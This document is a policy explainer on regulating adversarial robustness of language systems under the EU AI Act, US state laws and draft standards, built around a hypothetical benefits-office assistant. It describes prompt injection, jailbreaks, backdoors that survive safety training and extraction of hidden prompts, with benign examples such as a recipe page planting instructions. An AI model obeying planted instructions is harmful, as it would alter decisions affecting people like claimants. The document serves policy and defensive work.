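# Government policy for adversarial audits and robustness certification of deployed language systems

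## What adversarial attacks on language systems are, and what tests, audits and certificates do

A language system is a product in use that takes in or produces human language, such as a chatbot, a program that sorts complaints, or an agent that reads documents and acts on them. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system behave wrongly or reveal what it should not. The attacker often doesn't need access to the computers involved, because the text the system reads can carry the attack. Public policy against these attacks uses methods from older industries, such as testing the product, auditing the evidence and sometimes issuing a certificate. *Article 15*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the EU's AI Act, describes one such policy, which requires providers to design "high-risk" systems for an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity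 throughout their life.

### Models, systems and the people responsible for them

A model is the trained component inside a system. The system also includes the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can use, the filters around it and the data it draws on. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies, makes the same distinction. The EU's lawmakers wanted a clear distinction for legal certainty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*.

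A good test result for a model is only limited evidence that a system built on it is secure. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that a weakness in a widely used model can spread to the applications that other firms build on it, and that each application can add weaknesses of its own. For example, a model that has never seen a customer's files can leak them once a system gives it access. EU law makes a similar distinction between models and products, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). Once a provider has built a model into a product, the concern shifts from protecting the model to whether the product resists manipulation.

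An invented example, the benefits assistant, will help to distinguish attacks, tests, audits and certificates. A government benefits office uses the assistant to deal with claimants. A contractor built it on another company's general-purpose model. It handles 50,000 conversations a day, reads claimants' letters, looks up the office's written guidance and drafts changes to case records. A small classifier first sorts incoming letters by urgency.

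Under the definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the company behind the model is the provider of a general-purpose model, the contractor is a "downstream provider" because it integrates that model into a system, and the benefits office is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. An organisation that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, so the office would become one if it launched the assistant under its own brand. Claimants, whose payments are at stake, are not among the Act's "operators".

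### The families of attack

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants and what the attacker controls. The attacker may want to disrupt the service, manipulate its output, obtain private information or, with generative systems, enable uses that the owner has forbidden. Sorting by control is more useful to policymakers because it shows who could attempt an attack. Some attacks require control over the training data or the model, while others require only a chat window or control over a document that the system will read.

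Evasion, the oldest worry about classifiers, means altering an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong class, often without a human reader noticing anything odd. For example, someone could change the spelling in a scathing film review until a classifier labels it positive. In the benefits office, a claimant could try to make the classifier that sorts letters treat a routine query as an emergency.

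In a jailbreak, the user aims to get past restrictions on the model's output, as when a pupil gets a homework tutor to give the full answer although its provider allows only hints. A direct prompt injection also comes from the user, but it is defined by how it works. The system joins the user's text to its designer's instructions, and the user's text overrides them. For example, a shopper might get a store's chatbot to reply in rhyme despite its instructions to keep a sober tone. The categories overlap heavily, and Vassilev and colleagues place both under "direct prompting attacks". A claimant could try either in the assistant's chat window, perhaps to obtain a draft change that office rules forbid.

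In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material that a language system will later read on someone else's behalf, without interacting with the system directly. For example, a recipe page could contain a hidden line telling any AI that summarises it to recommend extra garlic, and a stranger's assistant would then recommend garlic when it summarised the page. The attack works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database runs commands that somebody has slipped into ordinary input. They also note that the victim is often the system's own user.

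This family of attacks is probably the most serious for the benefits assistant, because its job is to read letters written by other people. A letter from a claimant's landlord or former employer could contain instructions that change the assistant's draft on that claim. The danger grows with what the system can do, because an injected agent can misuse its tools as well as produce the bad answers an injected chatbot would.

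Poisoning usually happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with training data or the model itself so that the system misbehaves later. For example, a quiz bot may repeat a false answer that someone planted in a public trivia collection months before. A backdoor is a form of poisoning in which the misbehaviour stays dormant until a particular word or phrase appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived both later fine-tuning and additional safety training. The contractor therefore inherits any tampering in the model it builds on, and cannot read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) the way a programmer reads source code. An attacker can also reach the system through the office's store of written guidance.

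Extraction attacks obtain training data, hidden instructions or model details that should stay private. A harmless example is a museum visitor who gets the museum's chatbot to recite its instructions, including one to always mention the gift shop. In experiments that Vassilev and colleagues summarise, a small fixed set of queries recovered more than 60% of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset, and certain models revealed items such as email addresses at rates above 8%. Those experiments predate March 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the risk remains wherever a system gives a model private text, as the benefits assistant does with every case file it opens.

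Official sources differ slightly in how they classify these attacks. CEN-CENELEC count tampering with retrieved documents as data poisoning, whereas Vassilev and colleagues discuss poisoned retrieval databases under indirect prompt injection. CEN-CENELEC's definition of direct prompt injection also covers most jailbreaks. A statute that named only "data poisoning" would cover a doctored guidance document under the European definition but might not under the American one, so drafters would do better to describe the act as well as name it.

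No family of attacks has a complete remedy. Vassilev and colleagues observe that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the security proofs that modern cryptography often relies on, and that developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work. CEN-CENELEC state that their draft does not guarantee protection against every possible attack. One sensible response is to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what a compromised system can do. The benefits assistant, for example, drafts changes but does not make them, though this limit works only if somebody reads the drafts.

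### Attackers are different from noise

Language systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. Scans are smudged, people misspell words, and letters sent after a change in the law differ from last year's. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call resistance to such changes non-adversarial robustness and distinguish it from adversarial robustness, which concerns deliberate attacks. They stress that evidence of robustness is specific to the conditions tested. A system that copes with one kind of change may fail under another.

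The error rate on ordinary conversations does not show how hard it is to find a wording that defeats the assistant. Suppose ordinary noise spoils one conversation in ten thousand. At 50,000 conversations a day, the assistant makes about five such errors daily, scattered across claimants more or less at random, and a large enough sample of ordinary traffic would reveal the rate. But an attacker who finds a wording that works can reuse it on every claim they care about. The difficulty of finding one depends on what the attacker knows, from nothing beyond the chat window ("black-box") to the full workings of the system ("white-box"), and on the budget that a rule assumes the attacker has.

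Article 15 of the AI Act treats resilience against errors and faults as robustness, and puts poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality breaches under cybersecurity. Security researchers and *Regulating AI Agents* use "robustness" to mean resistance to deliberate attack. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, finds that both legal duties require resilience against disruptions to performance. But a contractor could still truthfully advertise a "robust" assistant after testing it only on smudged scans, so readers of such a claim should ask which kind of robustness it means.

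### Who vouches for what

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary of the two main international standards organisations, precisely defines terms that people often use interchangeably. They are easiest to tell apart by asking who makes the statement, what it is about and what evidence supports it.

| Statement | Who makes it | What it is about | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
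| Test result | The provider, the buyer or an independent laboratory | A measured characteristic of the product | A set procedure |
| Audit finding | An auditor inside or outside the firm | How far a product, process or firm meets requirements fixed beforehand | Test results, logs, documents and interviews |
| Declaration | The provider | The provider's own product meets stated requirements | The provider's own review of the evidence |
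| Certificate | A body independent of provider and user | Somebody else's product or process meets stated requirements | That body's review and decision |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | A laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial | An assessment of the laboratory or certifier |

A test of the benefits assistant might run several hundred planted letters through it and measure the share that altered the draft, called the attack success rate. An audit has to judge whether that result is good enough evidence for a claim. Owotogbe and colleagues say that a claim can be judged only if it specifies the system or component, the behaviour to maintain, the conditions, and the threshold for passing. The claim "the assistant is secure" meets none of these requirements. An audit also depends on the auditor's access. Some auditors can only send queries, some can inspect the model's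 internals, and some can see code, documentation and the provider's internal results.

ISO/IEC class an outside consultant's work as "first-party", the same category as the provider's own work, if the consultant acts on the provider's behalf and under its control. A team of attackers that the contractor hires and directs therefore produces first-party evidence, however skilled its members are. Tests that the benefits office runs before buying are second-party work. Only a body that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product can certify it. The AI Act defines the CE marking on European products as an indication by the provider, so the mark itself is not an outside body's verdict.

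Accreditation is an endorsement of the certifier, not of any particular system the certifier has examined. A certificate is also not a warranty, since ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees.

Owotogbe and colleagues come closest to showing how well audits of this kind work on AI systems, but they mostly show what practitioners want. From 2,890 records they selected 74 studies, and from these they drew 43 requirements that any robustness-auditing framework should meet. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate the requirements, and about 81% of the ratings expressed agreement. The practitioners also prompted a 44th requirement, on outside components and supply chains, which applies to the contractor because it did not make the model it uses. Nobody has yet tried the requirements in real audits, so the agreement is not evidence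 that such audits catch more weaknesses.

### Why a government might act, and why it might leave things alone

Buyers mostly cannot tell a well-defended system from a poorly defended one, so they have little basis for paying more for the better product. Suppose two contractors bid for the benefits office's business and only one has spent money on defences. Both demonstrations go smoothly because nobody attacks the systems, and the cheaper bid wins. Over time, this rewards firms for not spending on defences. Vassilev and colleagues were not writing about economics, but their findings help explain why buyers have trouble judging defences. Results from different studies are "routinely incomparable", new defences often look strong until somebody tries an attack that their inventors had not foreseen, and an organisation that deploys a model may be unable to detect a flaw planted in it.

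The other half of the argument is that a failure can harm people who had no part in the purchase. If a planted letter stops a claimant's payments, the claimant goes without money, despite having no choice of assistant, no contract with the contractor and no rival benefits office to take the claim to. Economists call such a cost an externality, and neither the buyer nor the seller has enough reason to prevent it.

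Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, is a suggestive parallel. Vassilev and colleagues report that in fields such as avionics and cryptography, its very high cost has confined it mainly to applications where regulation requires it. This could mean that markets undersupply assurance or that assurance costs more than most buyers think it is worth, and the observation alone does not show which.

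One argument for leaving robustness to the market is that optimising a system for robustness may make it less accurate and less fair across groups. In most cases no trade-off between these aims is mathematically best, and Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of tolerable risk because it depends so much on the use. On this view, a firm that sells a joke-writing bot should not have to buy the defences a benefits office needs. Large buyers can write security terms into contracts and check them with public tools such as Garak and PyRIT, which help developers look for weaknesses. Private certifiers can sell the information that buyers lack, and ISO/IEC recognise that an accreditation body's authority may come from contracts or market acceptance as well as from government. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide to American practice, also warns that excessive assessment requirements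 can raise costs and delay products.

The most awkward problem for a regulator is measurement. If specialists cannot compare defences reliably, a ministry cannot either, and by making certificates compulsory the state would endorse results that nobody knows how to interpret.

That objection is a good argument against rushing to certify, but a weaker one against any intervention, because a government could begin by requiring comparable tests or disclosure, which would also help private buyers. The contractual remedy also works only to the extent that the buyer bears the loss. A company that uses a chatbot to draft its own marketing copy will notice most failures and can change supplier, so there is little reason to protect it from its own purchase. The benefits office, however, may never see the losses that its claimants bear. American practice already roughly reflects this difference, according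 to *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, with assessments typically involving more oversight and independence as the perceived risk of non-compliance rises.

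## Deciding which systems and which attackers the rules cover

For oversight to increase with risk, legislators need a way to tell in advance which systems are risky. Existing laws classify systems either by their purpose or by how much computing power was used to train their models. A government can also set conditions on the systems it buys, or write rules for systems with certain abilities, such as agents that use tools.

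Four cases show how much the choice matters: a spam filter, a CV screener that ranks applicants for private employers, an email agent that reads its user's inbox and sends replies, and the benefits assistant. A small firm built the email agent on another company's model.

### By use

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can fall into that class. The first covers AI that is itself a product already requiring assessment by an outside body under EU law, such as certain medical devices, or that serves as a safety component in such a product. The second covers systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes recruitment, education, credit scoring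 and public benefits.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses, and set 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The lawmakers said they did this because technical standards and national authorities were running late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

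Under a transitional rule in the amendment, a system already on the market before the new date does not have to comply until someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A CV screener launched in November 2027 for private firms could therefore stay outside the rules for as long as its design stays the same, and so could new copies of it. This exemption may not last long, because firms often replace the models inside language systems, but that depends on whether regulators count a new model as a significant change.

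The case for deciding coverage by use is that harm depends on how a system is used, since the same model can write jokes and draft benefit decisions. The listed uses also affect people whom markets protect poorly, such as job applicants and claimants.

The EU's list of high-risk AI systems covers CV screeners because it includes systems that "analyse and filter job applications" (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*). According to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026), such a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences a hiring decision, even when a person makes the final one.

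The benefits assistant probably belongs there too. Annex III covers systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*. The Commission's draft guidelines reject the argument that the assistant only drafts and a caseworker decides, because human involvement does not change a system's purpose, according to a summary on Mondaq. The contractor could better argue that record-keeping is not evaluation, or that the system falls under the Act's exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm. Both arguments look unpromising for an assistant whose drafts can stop a payment, though either might work for one that only updated addresses.

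The spam filter is not on the list, and hardly anyone would want it there, although spammers attack such filters every day.

The email agent serves none of the listed high-risk purposes, but it is an obvious target for indirect prompt injection because it reads whatever strangers send and can act on it. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, it is unsettled how far a provider can keep an agent out of the high-risk class by describing its purpose narrowly. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses consistently in all its materials, and a disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. DLA Piper (2026) reads this as a presumption against broadly marketed systems. But an email agent would still fall outside the class if its provider ruled out recruitment and benefits work in every document, and it would be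 just as exposed to hostile mail.

### By compute and revenue

Three US states base coverage on the model instead. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which dates from December 2025, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which became law on 6 July 2026, both take effect on 1 January 2027.

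KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) lists the same two thresholds for all three laws. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer of such a model is a "large frontier developer", with heavier duties, if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a further condition for New York, $100 million in computing costs, which probably comes from the bill before it was amended.

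By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training text. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, slightly under the 10^26 threshold. Illinois also counts later fine-tuning by the developer, so fine-tuning that used another 2 × 10^25 operations would put the model over the threshold.

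Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a state disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, and must publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor from 1 January 2028. The duties to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents have no later date of their own, so they begin with the act in 2027. Legal summaries differ on some of these dates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections as starting in 2027, while KPMG gives a later date for the audit but none for the safety framework.

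A compute threshold spares small firms and is easy to apply, because the developer can work out the figure before releasing the model. KPMG notes that only a few companies may meet the thresholds now, though the number could rise rapidly by 2030. Regulating the supplier also makes sense for flaws that spread from one model into many products. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) defends the three laws, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right start for a technology that moves too fast for prescriptive rules.

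But it misses nearly all the attacks at issue here. The firms selling the four products may not have trained a frontier model. If the benefits assistant runs on one, that model's developer has duties, but they mainly concern "catastrophic risk". In Illinois this means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped with a mass-casualty weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. A planted letter that cuts off one claimant's rent money falls far short of this definition.

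The sponsors of these laws were trying to solve a different problem, so this is less a fault in the laws than a reason not to rely on them here. The laws' future is also uncertain, because the White House issued an executive order in December 2025 against "onerous and excessive" state AI laws, and KPMG considers it unclear whether the three acts will be challenged under it.

### By customer or by capability

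A government can set terms for what it buys without a new statute. The benefits office could refuse any bid that lacks an attack test, without waiting until December 2027. As the buyer, it can also demand access that a regulator would need legal powers to obtain. Procurement terms cover the benefits assistant and the office's own spam filter, though a line in the contract may be enough for the filter. They don't cover the CV screener or the email agent when the customer is private. They can also miss these systems inside government, since a caseworker can sign up for a free email agent without a tender.

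Rules that determine coverage by what a system can do would fit prompt injection best. They would cover systems that read material outsiders can write and can then take consequential actions, such as sending a message or changing a record. Neither the AI Act nor the three state laws define their scope this way. The EU's 2026 amendment uses the term "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that an assessment body is competent to examine. *Regulating AI Agents* attributes the Act's difficulties with agents to an assumption that a system has clear boundaries at deployment and fairly stable risks afterwards.

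The rules would be hard to draft. A loose definition of acting would include a spam filter, because it reads strangers' mail and moves some of it out of sight. A strict definition that covers only systems acting without anyone's approval would exempt the benefits assistant, which only drafts. Abilities also change after sale. Once a customer connects a payment tool to the email agent, the provider's classification is out of date.

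| Case | Use (EU list) | Compute and revenue (three states) | Customer (procurement) | Capability (reads outsiders' text and acts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | No | No | Only if a public body buys it | Only if moving mail counts as acting |
| CV screener | Yes | No, though the model's developer may have duties | Only if a public employer buys it | Only if ranking counts as acting |
| Email agent | Only if its maker fails to exclude listed uses | No, though the model's developer may have duties | Only if a public body buys it | Yes |
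| Benefits assistant | Very probably | No, though the model's developer may have duties | Yes | Only if drafting counts as acting |

Existing law is most likely to miss email agents, which are also among the systems most exposed to attack. A legislature concerned about attacks would do well to keep a list of covered uses and add a short test of what a system can do. That test should count a draft or ranking as an action wherever staff usually approve it, because a tired caseworker who accepts every draft does little to stop an attack. The rules need not cover spam filters, which customers can look after themselves.

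### Dividing duties along the supply chain

Someone must also be responsible for each system the rules cover. For the benefits assistant, that could be the model's provider, the contractor or the office. Under the AI Act, as Punzi and colleagues explain, the downstream provider, here the contractor, has final responsibility for a high-risk system's compliance. A model company that sells its own CV screener has the duties of both a model provider and a downstream provider. The state laws place duties on the model's developer but not on the contractor or the office, unless one of them trains a frontier model.

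The Illinois act counts the computing power used for fine-tuning together with that used in the original training run, so a contractor that lightly fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model might seem to have trained one. The act defines a developer as a person who trains a model "using" that much computing power, which suggests that the contractor is not covered, but a drafter copying the clause should say so explicitly.

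The AI Act's choice is reasonable, because the contractor knows which tools and documents the system uses. *Regulating AI Agents* observes that the model's provider cannot fully foresee risks that arise only in a particular set-up. But the contractor may not know enough about the model. Punzi and colleagues worked through a hypothetical recruitment system with a bank's developers and compliance staff, and concluded that a firm using a third-party model may struggle to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies. They did not count how often suppliers refuse to provide it.

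The European Parliament and Council tried to narrow this gap in the 2026 amendment. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must now agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open. The amendment also covers customers who turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one. If a recruiter sets the email agent to rank applicants, the recruiter becomes the provider, and the agent's maker must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing.

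The maker owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. This exception is large because cautious lawyers will add that statement as a matter of course, leaving the recruiter with all the duties and little of the information. A country borrowing the European text could deny the exception to makers that knowingly keep serving customers like the recruiter.

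For the benefits assistant, it is sensible to make each party responsible for what it can fix. The model's provider can train the model to ignore instructions buried in letters, and can tell the contractor where the model still fails. The contractor chooses the tools and filters, so it should test the assembled system. The office decides who may edit the written guidance and whether caseworkers have time to read the drafts. A contract that made the office answer for every injected letter would put the burden on the party least able to prevent one. *Regulating AI Agents* cites American experience of software providers shifting risk onto users this way.

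### Describing the attacker

A rule that requires systems to "resist attack" should include a threat model, which describes the attacker's access, skill, budget and number of tries. Without one, the requirement means little, because almost any system will withstand somebody who tries once and gives up, and probably none will withstand every attacker.

A partial example is the EU's 2026 amendment, which bans AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 and covers a system built for other purposes if it lacks reasonable safeguards and such output is "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification. The recitals, which explain the law's intent, add that providers must consider foreseeable ways around those safeguards. This implies that the attacker covered is an ordinary user who works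 with the product much as sold and can get the result more than once, but not someone who retrains the model.

The ban is more specific than Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires only an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. But it sets no limit on an attacker's budget or number of tries, so a provider and a regulator could disagree in good faith about whether three hours of rewording a prompt is foreseeable.

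The rule should describe attackers' access separately for each channel. For a claims assistant, for example, claimants can type into the chat window, strangers can post letters, and a few staff and suppliers can edit the guidance. The rule should also specify what attackers know. It is safer to assume they know which defences are in place, since vendors advertise them and attackers can sometimes extract a system's hidden instructions.

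Skill and budget used to go together because skilled attackers were scarce and expensive. Language models weaken that link because they can do some of the skilled work for anyone who pays for access. The Illinois General Assembly already lists, as one route to catastrophe, a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A rule should therefore not treat a small budget as a sign of low skill, and should assume the attacker has software to write, send and refine attempts.

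Automation makes the number of tries important. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at one in a thousand, a hundred tries give the attacker about a 10% chance, and a thousand tries about 63%. At 50,000 conversations a day, a thousand attempts would make up 2% of one day's traffic. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from failures will succeed more often than the formula predicts, and one who keeps resending a message that the filter always blocks will succeed less often. But unless the rule sets some figure for n, the same assistant could pass or fail depending on how many times the tester tries. The office can also reduce n by limiting how many messages each claimant may send, an inexpensive defence that deserves credit under the rule.

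A threat model for the benefits assistant might describe an outsider who can send twenty letters and a thousand chat messages in a month. This attacker has $1,000, can use any AI tool sold to the public, knows the general design of the defences, and has no access to the model's weights or the office's computers. The attack succeeds if a single draft departs from office rules in the way the attacker wanted. A separate entry would cover a supplier's employee who can edit the guidance. The rule should also name the attackers it leaves out, perhaps a foreign intelligence service that steals the model, so that nobody assumes a system that passes is protected against them.

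Those figures are illustrative, and real ones would go out of date faster than a legislature could amend them. A statute could require the four elements and leave the numbers to an agency. California does something similar, with its Department of Technology reviewing the definitions in the state's law every year, according to KPMG. An attacker's assumed budget needs revising at least as often as a compute threshold does.

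## Writing the minimum robustness requirement

After describing the attacker, a rule must state how well the system has to resist that attacker. Legislators can require a result in general terms, require a process, or set a number. For example, a food safety law could require a kitchen to serve food that is safe to eat, to check its fridges every morning and keep a log, or to store chilled food at 8 °C or below.

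A general duty to serve safe food covers dangers that nobody listed, but a cook learns only afterwards whether an inspector agrees that the food was safe. A required log takes minutes to check, but a cook can keep a complete one even if the fridge is broken. A required temperature leaves the least to argue about, and it works because bacteria grow at much the same rate from year to year. Attackers of language systems change their methods, often in response to the defences they meet, so a robustness threshold that was meaningful last year may mean little now.

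The AI Act uses general words for high-risk systems and a process for the most capable models. It sets no pass mark for either.

### Article 15, phrase by phrase

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* points out that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent". This matters to the contractor behind the benefits assistant because its model supplier will release new versions. If a new version writes better drafts but resists planted letters slightly less well, it is unclear whether the assistant still performs consistently.

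Article 15(4) deals with accidents and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Taken literally, this means as resilient as engineering allows, at any price. That is hard to reconcile with "appropriate", and a court would probably read the two terms together and take cost into account.

The system must be resilient to "errors, faults or inconsistencies", which the same legal analysis reads as unintentional failures. These may arise "within the system or the environment in which the system operates", so faults in the office's scanner and claims database count as well as faults in the model. The words "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" cover a claimant who gives two different dates of birth. The paragraph allows providers to use backups and fail-safe plans, and it requires them to deal with feedback loops if their systems keep learning after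 sale. For example, if the assistant learned from approved drafts, it would also learn from the mistakes that tired caseworkers had approved.

Article 15(5) requires systems to be "resilient" against attacks in which "unauthorised third parties" try to "alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting the system's vulnerabilities. The provider's measures must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Oddly, the text is more demanding about accidents than about attacks, since only the paragraph on accidents contains the words "as possible".

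"Unauthorised third parties" is the weakest phrase in the paragraph. It clearly covers a landlord who hides instructions in a letter. But a claimant typing into the chat window is an authorised user, and a supplier's employee who edits the office's guidance has permission to do so. The legal analysis places jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, which is sensible, though users are the ones who attempt them. A country borrowing the text would do better to write "anyone without authority to change how the system behaves", which covers all three.

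The phrase "use, outputs or performance" might not cover an attacker who copies information without changing anything. A later sentence covers this case by listing confidentiality attacks among the threats that providers must address "where appropriate". A contractor could also use the phrase about exploiting vulnerabilities to argue that a model which obeys an instruction in a letter has no vulnerability, because it was built to follow instructions.

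The European Commission separated accidents from attacks in its first draft of the AI Act, which moved resistance to attack under cybersecurity. EU ethics guidelines from 2019 had treated it as part of technical robustness, and the older EU Cybersecurity Act covers both accidental and deliberate threats. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects on which it has requested standards, so the split creates two sets of paperwork.

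### Article 55 and the duty to test

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The model in the earlier calculation took 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the American threshold and nine times the European one.

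Providers of these models must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

This is a process rule. The provider may do the testing itself, since the article does not require an outside tester. It must keep a record that a regulator can inspect, and it cannot merely record a serious weakness, because the purpose of the testing includes mitigation. But the article sets no level of risk at which the provider may stop. Referring to the "state of the art" lets the requirement keep up with better methods, provided that somebody decides what the state of the art is. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline with an update from 21 October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet requested a standard for general-purpose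 models and was pointing providers to a voluntary code of practice instead.

The contractor cannot use its supplier's Article 55 results in place of its own tests. Article 55 does not require the model's provider to look for letters that cause a claimant to lose rent money, because one claimant's loss is too small a harm to count, as it is under the American state laws. The article also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it, but that mainly protects the model from theft.

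### The draft European standard

The draft standard prEN 18282, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, is supposed to supply the detail that Article 15(5) lacks. CEN-CENELEC issued the draft in May 2026. It is written for high-risk systems, though other providers may use it. Its scope repeats the Act's five classes of threat almost word for word, and its definitions make them easier to apply.

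| Threat class | Meaning in the draft | Example at the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Tampering with training data or with material the system retrieves | A supplier's employee plants a false rule in the written guidance |
| Model poisoning | Tampering with a model, its training process or a ready-made component | The contractor unknowingly builds on a model with a backdoor |
| Adversarial attacks or model evasion | Inputs that upset the system's correct behaviour | A claimant gets the letter-sorting classifier to mark a routine query as urgent |
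| Confidentiality attacks | Extracting private data, model details or hidden instructions | A user obtains details from somebody else's case file |
| Model flaws | Weaknesses in design, configuration or implementation that an attacker can exploit | The model fails to separate a letter's contents from its own instructions |

A model flaw is a weakness, while the other four are attacks, so one incident can easily fall into two classes. The definition is still useful because CEN-CENELEC note that a flaw can arise from "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", which rebuts the contractor's argument that a model that follows its instructions has no vulnerability.

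Indirect prompt injection, the attack that most threatens the assistant, fits the scheme less well. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", such as noise added to an image, which doesn't describe a paragraph of instructions planted in a letter. The broader definition of model evasion does cover it, and the draft also defines prompt injection separately, but its section on threats to generative models takes up less than two of more than fifty pages. The classes come from older research on classifiers, and a legislature starting afresh in 2026 would probably list injection first.

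For each class, the draft has separate subsections on measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack. Suppose the attack is a planted letter:

- To prevent it from working, the contractor could keep the text of letters apart from the assistant's instructions.
- To detect it, software could flag any draft that has nothing to do with the claimant's request.
- The office could respond by holding every draft based on that letter.
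- The contractor could resolve the problem by fixing the weakness and checking older drafts for the same trick.
- To control the damage, the office could require a second caseworker to approve any draft that stops a payment.

Four of these five measures are for when prevention fails. The list is more useful than the single word "resilient" because it makes clear that a provider with only a good filter has met only part of the requirement.

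The testing clause covers poisoning, adversarial inputs, confidentiality, the exploitation of models or algorithms, and red-team exercises that combine several attacks. It also covers which events in a system's life should trigger a test. The adversarial testing part includes a subsection on what the attacker is assumed to know. If a rule leaves those assumptions to the provider, the provider can choose ones that make the test easier to pass.

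The clause ends with less than a page of acceptance criteria. That is too short to list thresholds for every high-risk use, from CV screening to credit scoring, so providers will probably have to set many thresholds themselves.

The draft disclaims any guarantee against all attacks. CEN-CENELEC also allow a provider to use alternative measures where a technique is "not reasonably attainable", if the provider justifies them in its technical documentation. Some such exception is necessary, because nobody has a complete defence against injection and a rule requiring one would ban the product. But a provider can also use the exception to avoid an expensive defence by writing a persuasive justification, and how often that happens will depend on who reads the documentation. The draft also leaves conventional security to other standards, so if an outsider steals a password and uses it to edit the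 office's guidance, the contractor needs one standard for the theft and another for the poisoned guidance.

None of this is final. The German consultation on CEN-CENELEC's draft closed on 15 July 2026, and European Parliament Research lists only one harmonised AI Act standard as published by October, on quality management, with the rest still under development. The standards bodies had already missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and set a target of making the standards available by the end of 2026. The catalogue entry for prEN 18282 now gives a publication date of 12 January 2027. The standard will have legal effect only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. If the January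 date holds, the Commission and the firms will share less than eleven months before the high-risk duties begin.

### ETSI's baseline

A second European standard, EN 304 223, is already finished. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published it in late 2025 to set baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, describes it as closely aligned with a voluntary British code of practice from January 2025. Woolslayer is policy counsel at HackerOne, which sells the kinds of testing and vulnerability reporting the standard promotes, so Woolslayer's enthusiasm for it needs some discounting.

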